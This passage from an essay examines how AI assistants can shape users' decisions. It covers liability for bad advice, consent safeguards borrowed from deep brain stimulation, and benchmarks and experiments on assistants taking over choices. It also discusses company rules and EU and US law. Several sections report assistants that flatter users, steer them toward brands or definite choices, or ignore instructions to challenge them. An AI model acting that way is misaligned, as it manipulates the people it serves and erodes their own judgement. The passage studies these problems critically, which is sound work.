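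Whether bad advice counts as a defect is less certain. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that, under the old directive, the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is not a product. An AI company may argue that its assistant's answers are information, like the column. The injured person can reply that the answers are how the software behaves, and that software that designs a dangerous medication schedule is defective. The second argument seems better because an assistant tailors its answer to one person's circumstances, but courts have not yet decided.

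The directive also does not cover purely financial losses. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue for damage caused by careless use of AI. People who lose money through an assistant's advice therefore rely mainly on contracts, financial regulation and each country's ordinary rules on negligence.

### A bus driver's pension

Suppose Graham, a 63-year-old bus driver in Leeds, plans to retire in two years. He asks the assistant in his pension provider's app where to keep his £120,000 until then. It recommends putting everything into a technology fund because the fund has doubled in five years. He does so, the fund halves, and he loses £60,000. The advice was bad from the start, because someone who needs his money soon can't wait for prices to recover. The provider would have noticed the problem if it had tested the app on people close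 to retirement.

The provider is mostly to blame. It offered the assistant to give advice that people would act on, so Graham's decision to follow that advice does not break the chain of causation. English law has allowed claims for careless advice since the House of Lords decided Hedley Byrne v Heller in 1963, if the adviser took on responsibility for the advice and the other person reasonably relied on it. Graham may be slightly to blame, because most people know that funds can fall. If he had moved only part of his money, as people typically did in the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, he would have lost less, but the provider would have been just as careless.

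Suppose a notice above the recommendation had stated that the assistant ignores retirement dates and that this fund could halve within a year, and Graham had read it and gone ahead. He would bear much more of the responsibility, because he would have known what he needed to know. The provider would still bear some, because it could have fixed the fault instead of describing it. A line at the bottom of the screen stating that AI can make mistakes would have changed very little, because Graham would not have known which mistake to look for. In Hedley Byrne, a bank escaped liability because it had given its reference "without responsibility". English courts would now also ask whether such a disclaimer was fair to a consumer.

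Suppose instead that there was no notice, and that the fund's managers were secretly paying the provider for each customer the assistant sent them. Graham is no more to blame than he was at the start, and perhaps less, because he could not allow for a payment he didn't know about. The provider is much more to blame, since it has gone from carelessness to something close to deceit. It would also have a harder time denying that it benefited from its influence over him. The provider's blame has grown while Graham's has hardly changed, so the two of them are not dividing a fixed amount.

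Graham would bear more responsibility if he had spent thirty years as a pension adviser before driving buses, because he would have seen at once that the recommendation was unsuitable. A court could reduce his damages heavily for his own carelessness, or find that he had not reasonably relied on the app at all. But the app would be no better designed, and the provider would not have known that this customer could spot its mistake. Morally, the provider would have been as careless towards him as towards anyone else, and only lucky that he knew better.

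Finally, suppose that Graham has early dementia and no special knowledge, and that he told the assistant in the same conversation that he keeps forgetting what he has agreed to. He may not be to blame at all. The provider is more to blame than in the original case, because its system continued to advise him despite a clear sign that he needed help. If he had not mentioned his forgetfulness and nobody could have guessed it, he would have the same excuse, but the provider would be only as much at fault as it was for giving careless advice to a healthy man.

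## Which safeguards protect a person's own judgement?

Graham might recover some of his pension in court, and the threat of such claims gives providers a reason to test their apps. But compensation comes only after someone has acted on bad advice, and it can't help a person who never finds out that an assistant changed her mind. Doctors who offer DBS face the same problem, because a patient may not notice that the current has changed her. They protect her in several ways, some of which would also work for people who use AI assistants.

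### Consent to becoming different

Before consenting to deep brain stimulation, a patient should know about the risks of bleeding and infection, and also that she may become more impulsive or lose interest in things she cared about. She can hardly agree to a change that nobody mentioned. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review of interview studies, notes that the patients and relatives in the study by Thomson and colleagues seemed to have limited awareness of the risk of such changes.

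People who have tried every other treatment may also agree too quickly. *From lobotomy to connectomics*, a review of psychiatric surgery, warns that they may mistake an experiment for care designed around their needs. *Neurocognitive Predictors of Response in Treatment Resistant Depression* describes a Toronto trial in which two independent psychiatrists saw each candidate, and six to eight weeks passed between referral and consent. The researchers also encouraged candidates to bring a relative to later discussions.

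Understanding the risks of a treatment is not enough if the treatment changes how much they matter to the patient. Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019), in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act*, criticised the legal test for consent to psychosurgery in England and Wales because it mentioned only understanding. For deep brain stimulation (DBS), they wanted doctors to certify that a patient can also weigh what she understands. They also suggested discussing her reasons with her again during treatment, since stimulation continues for years and may alter her values. Torres Díaz, Ayerbe Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, found no evidence that typical candidates with depression or obsessive–compulsive disorder are worse at deciding than other DBS patients. The reason to repeat consent is therefore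 that the treatment might change any patient's values.

The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant is a page of terms that few people read. A better page would help only a little, because nobody knows in advance what a user will discuss. A surgeon knows what the electrodes are for, but Nadia opened the app to complain about a bad day and was planning her resignation three months later. The company could ask for her consent again when the subject changes, and tell her that assistants tend to side with their users. This would resemble repeated consent, except that the company profits if she keeps using the app.

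### A record from before

Doctors also record what a patient is like before surgery, because memory is unreliable and the person remembering may have changed. Merner and colleagues, for example, had patients name in advance the characteristics they most feared losing. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* recommends assessing personality before and during stimulation.

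Most people could not say when an assistant began to affect how they think, and Nadia may have used one for years before she mentioned her job. But before she asks for advice on a particular decision, she can write down what she is inclined to do and why. The participants in the pension experiment did something similar when they chose a portfolio before seeing the recommendation. If Nadia's reasons have changed by the end of the conversation, she can check where the new ones came from. Her note would not reveal a slow shift in her values that began before she wrote it.

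### Relatives and small steps

Relatives can report changes that a patient misses. Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023), in *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, compared 48 people with Parkinson's before surgery and more than a year after it. In questionnaires, families tended to report more apathy and poorer self-management after surgery, though the differences narrowly missed statistical significance. All the patients and caregivers considered the declines in thinking, voice and speech tolerable, given how much else had improved.

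Families of AI users are in a weaker position, because they see the resignation letter but not the conversations that led to it. Nadia could show her sister the conversations, but people confide in assistants partly because nobody else is listening. Her sister was also waiting for a loan, so she would hardly be neutral. Closed-loop deep brain stimulation offers a better model. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* suggests that patients discuss early on when a doctor may step in, and choose a caregiver who can help adjust the settings or find medical care. An adult user could likewise choose a trusted friend. The assistant would suggest calling that friend before any large decision, but would not send the friend anything.

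DBS teams also raise the current gradually, because they can't predict how much a particular patient will tolerate. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a procedure in which doctors waited a month after surgery and then raised the voltage in steps of 0.2 or 0.5 volts. They watched for hypomania, a milder form of mania, which appeared within a minute if the stimulation caused it. *Deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant obsessive compulsive disorder* reports on ten patients, two of whom became euphoric and talked excessively as doctors adjusted their settings. Both were in hospital, so staff noticed quickly. They reduced or stopped the current after some hours, and the symptoms disappeared at once.

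This works because the current has a measurable strength, its effects can appear quickly, and someone is monitoring them. Conversation has no comparable dose. A company can release a new memory feature to a few users first and look for problems, but that protects the average user and does not tailor the feature to Nadia. Hours of use are easy to count, but an hour spent on spreadsheets is not the same exposure as an hour spent on a failing marriage. Even if she used the assistant less, she would keep the opinions she had already formed.

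### Instructions given in advance

Deep brain stimulation may also change a patient's wish to continue with it. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes a hypothetical woman who welcomes her new desires while the current is on and asks for more stimulation. When the current is off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. She could tell her doctors beforehand which of the two answers to follow.

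Such an instruction has limited force. According to *Consent in flux*, a paper on brain–computer interfaces, doctors generally do not treat advance instructions as binding on a competent person who has since changed her mind. The paper argues that a change of preference does not show that she decides less well, and that she now has experience she lacked when she gave the instruction. So an instruction matters most for patients who lose competence, as the Dutch patient did when he became manic. For patients who remain competent, it is evidence of what they used to want.

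Users of assistants can give instructions much more easily. Nadia could tell hers to mention her rent whenever she talks about resigning, or never to recommend a purchase after midnight. The assistant can then repeat her own words back to her, which is less paternalistic than a warning somebody else wrote. But she could cancel the instruction in seconds, probably just when she needed it. Online gambling firms in Britain must make customers wait 24 hours before a higher deposit limit takes effect. The same delay on cancelling instructions would leave Nadia free to change her mind while protecting her from a decision made on a bad evening.

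### Independent review

Researchers who have spent years on a treatment want patients to try it, and desperate patients want to be accepted into a trial. In *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2017) therefore brought in an ethicist from another university, also a psychiatrist specialising in eating disorders. They recommend that someone independent of the trial judge whether each patient can consent, including whether she feels able to act against the illness. Their framework also covers who will speak up for patients in distress and who will look after the device once the research ends.

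Pugh, Aziz and colleagues found that doctors in England and Wales could in theory have given a psychiatric patient deep brain stimulation without consent and, for the first three months, without independent approval. Queensland, by contrast, had passed a law requiring both consent and a tribunal's approval.

Nobody with a duty to Nadia has considered whether three months of nightly conversations are good for her. An independent reviewer could not assess this for hundreds of millions of users, and software that did so would have to read their private conversations. But outsiders can test the assistant itself.

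### Testing how assistants treat people's choices

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models on six kinds of behaviour that the researchers think support human agency. They used an AI model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each kind. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply by starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
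|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, for example, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
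| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

Scores varied greatly between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall and scored 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. But Anthropic's models did worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1%, while Meta's scored 56.2%. Newer models were not reliably better. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

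When someone asked for a major decision, the typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. It is debatable whether this deserves a low score, since a friend who says "it's your choice, but I'd take the job" still leaves the decision to the other person. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such cases, and ask companies not to treat the scores as targets. The test also uses single messages, so it can't detect influence that builds up over months, and it includes no models newer than 2025.

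*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test with longer conversations, in which ten models talked to simulated users for up to six turns. In tests of agency and purpose, the models showed the behaviour the researchers wanted in 56.0% of cases and avoided the behaviour the researchers did not want in 43.9%. Results were worse in tests of giving information while leaving the choice to the user, where the figures were 47.1% and 25.6%.

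In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure but dull job against a better one in another city. The model offered a way to compare them and asked sensible questions. When the user grew impatient and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." The user questioned this, and the model admitted that it had been too certain and went back to the pros and cons.

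The scores are low partly because the simulated users pushed hard. Reviewers thought the pressure was significant or extreme in 71% of a sample of conversations, so the scores do not measure how often assistants take over in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Luna marked all the conversations, although it was one of the ten models being tested, and it ranked second, behind Terra, another OpenAI model. Outside experts agreed with its verdicts in 83% of the cases they reviewed, which makes serious favouritism less likely but does not rule it out.

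### Making people think first

Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people stop and reason before they can accept a suggestion, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, this reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but participants often found the most effective versions frustrating.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group had to look for hidden assumptions in the plan, another had to say what would happen if an important step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth got no prompt.

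The paper's abstract describes the prompt about assumptions as the most effective at reducing overreliance. But people who got it accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts only when compared with the "what if" group, and none of the prompts worked significantly better than going without one. In one of the paper's statistical models, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not measurably improve their judgement. The prompts did not detectably increase mental effort.

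Warnings given when manipulation is detected have better support. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an assistant set up to flatter them, favour certain brands and use other manipulative tactics. For some, a separate program monitored the conversation and warned them through a cartoon dog when it detected a tactic. These people followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people who saw no warnings. People who also had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Explaining the tactics beforehand did not significantly help.

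Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits from the other versions. It is also unclear whether the warnings improved anyone's judgement. Participants could report manipulation whenever they noticed it, but 80% never did, and those who saw warnings were no more aware of it afterwards. Some may simply have avoided whatever the dog objected to. That is useful when the dog is right, but a mistaken warning could steer people away from good advice.

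An assistant that tries to make people reflect may also unsettle them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomised trial in which young adults thought about their careers for four days. Some talked to an agent running on GPT-4o, and others wrote answers to nearly the same questions in a survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. They were also more flexible, so the effect may not have been all bad.

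The survey had one question for each decision, but the agent asked again when people hesitated, and those it pressed the most times had the most doubt afterwards. The pressing may not have caused the doubt, since people who already had doubts may have hesitated more and so been pressed more. Even so, if assistants check in with users from time to time, as Sharma and colleagues propose, they would need to accept "I don't know yet" as an answer.

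### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for how its models should behave, forbids an assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda. Under these rules, steering includes psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts. The assistant may raise concerns about a plan but should leave the decision to the user. A separate rule forbids flattery, which is needed because an assistant that only tries to please Nadia has no agenda in the ordinary sense but could still persuade her to leave her job.

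Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers users' thinking in more detail. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, encourage independent thinking, and be wary of promoting its own views. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who wants working code doesn't have to be taught how to write it. This standard is close to Christman's test and just as hard to apply, because Claude has to guess what Nadia would think if she reflected.

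Both companies therefore prohibit the worst of what might have happened in Nadia's conversations, but users benefit only if the models follow these rules. The agent that Nepal and colleagues studied had instructions not to flatter people and to challenge them gently. It kept to its limit on reply length, but it praised people in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. A missing challenge is harder to detect than an overlong reply, because someone has to read the conversation to notice it.

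In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google attribute part of the problem to training on users' immediate reactions, which reveal little about whether months of use weaken people's agency. Such training rewards flattery, so it works against any rule that forbids it.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A system falls under the main ban only if it meets four conditions:

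- It uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

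The version of Graham's case in which fund managers secretly paid his pension provider probably meets all four conditions. Hiding the payment was deceptive, he could not take it into account, he would presumably have chosen differently, and he lost £60,000. The version in which the provider was merely careless does not meet the first condition.

Unplanned flattery is harder to classify, because the Act requires a manipulative technique to be purposeful. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, extend the ban to systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. But they would not cover an assistant that was only slightly too agreeable, and Nadia's happy resignation may not count as significant harm. The third condition is also difficult to prove, because even a controlled experiment shows only a system's average effect, and a court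 would have to decide whether the system affected her.

A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has similar conditions about distortion and harm but does not require a manipulative technique. An app that took advantage of Graham's dementia could fall under it, but Nadia's fear of being timid is not among the vulnerabilities it covers.

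### Human oversight

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. On a sensible reading, the pseudo-choices that Faas and colleagues described would not meet this requirement.

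The duty in Article 14 covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices, so it normally excludes a general assistant that discusses careers. It also mainly protects people affected by someone else's decision. If an AI system recommends rejecting a job applicant, Article 14 should help the recruiter to disagree, but it doesn't protect a person making a decision about her own life.

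The duty was to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. The date for the bans in Article 5 did not change.

### Companion chatbots and brain devices

American states have concentrated on chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a plan for dealing with suicidal users. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Washington State's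 law, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further by banning manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged.

Many users already know they are talking to an AI and don't need the reminders that say so. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who knew that AI had written the flattering replies were no less affected by them. A reminder to take a break may help more, because it gives someone a chance to stop and sleep.

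China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, forbid providers from manipulating users emotionally or encouraging them to become dependent, and require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. An assistant that encourages dependence will be hard to distinguish from one that people simply like.

Brain devices have their own international standard. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and regulate products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. Neurotechnology should not be used on children except for treatment. The recommendation is not binding, and it does not cover an assistant that only reads what people type. It would apply to a headset that detected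 Nadia's fear from her brain signals, but not to an assistant that learned about the fear from her messages.

### Objections to protecting people

Safeguards also burden people who don't need them. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of about 250,000 conversations with chatbots, classified 72% as led by the human and 18% as mostly or entirely the work of the AI. If that is right, asking users to think first in every conversation would mostly interrupt people who were already thinking. The figures cover all kinds of tasks, though, so they are weak evidence about conversations in which someone asks whether to get divorced.

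Protection can also be condescending. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue against banning warm or emotional replies for everyone, because some isolated people benefit from them. They expect users who lose this support to move to unsupervised tools, which is plausible, but they offer no measurements. They also object to special rules based only on membership in a vulnerable group, since a person can become fragile within months, for example after a divorce. They want assistants to respond to signs of trouble in the conversation, but to treat minors with extra care from the start. This avoids labelling people, but it depends on the assistant reading the signs correctly, and some users would find such scrutiny more intrusive than a fixed rule.

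Users ignore many warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that an assistant was steering them, and labelling products as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. Warnings also become less effective when people see them too often. A company may still like warnings, because they cost little and make the user look careless when something goes wrong.

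The most serious objection is that people often want somebody else to decide, and may be right to. Nobody has time to become an expert on pensions, boilers and visas. Someone who leaves these decisions to a reliable adviser so that she can spend her evenings with her children is living by her own values. An assistant that kept handing the decisions back to her would be following an ideal of independence she does not share.

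A person can sensibly defer to an assistant only if she would learn about a good reason to stop, as the woman with the seizure implant would have if her doctor had called. An assistant's user can still defer, but she needs to be told about any payments behind a recommendation and any known faults, and she needs a record of what the assistant told her.

Delays are harder to justify because they restrict people for their own good, so it makes sense to reserve them for decisions that are difficult to undo. Users should also be able to switch them off in advance. Someone who does so while calm would bear some responsibility for what follows, much as the drowsy driver does for staying on the road. An assistant should not make Nadia defend her choice of restaurant. But if she asks it to send her resignation at midnight, waiting until morning would do her almost no harm, provided she has wanted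 to leave for years.
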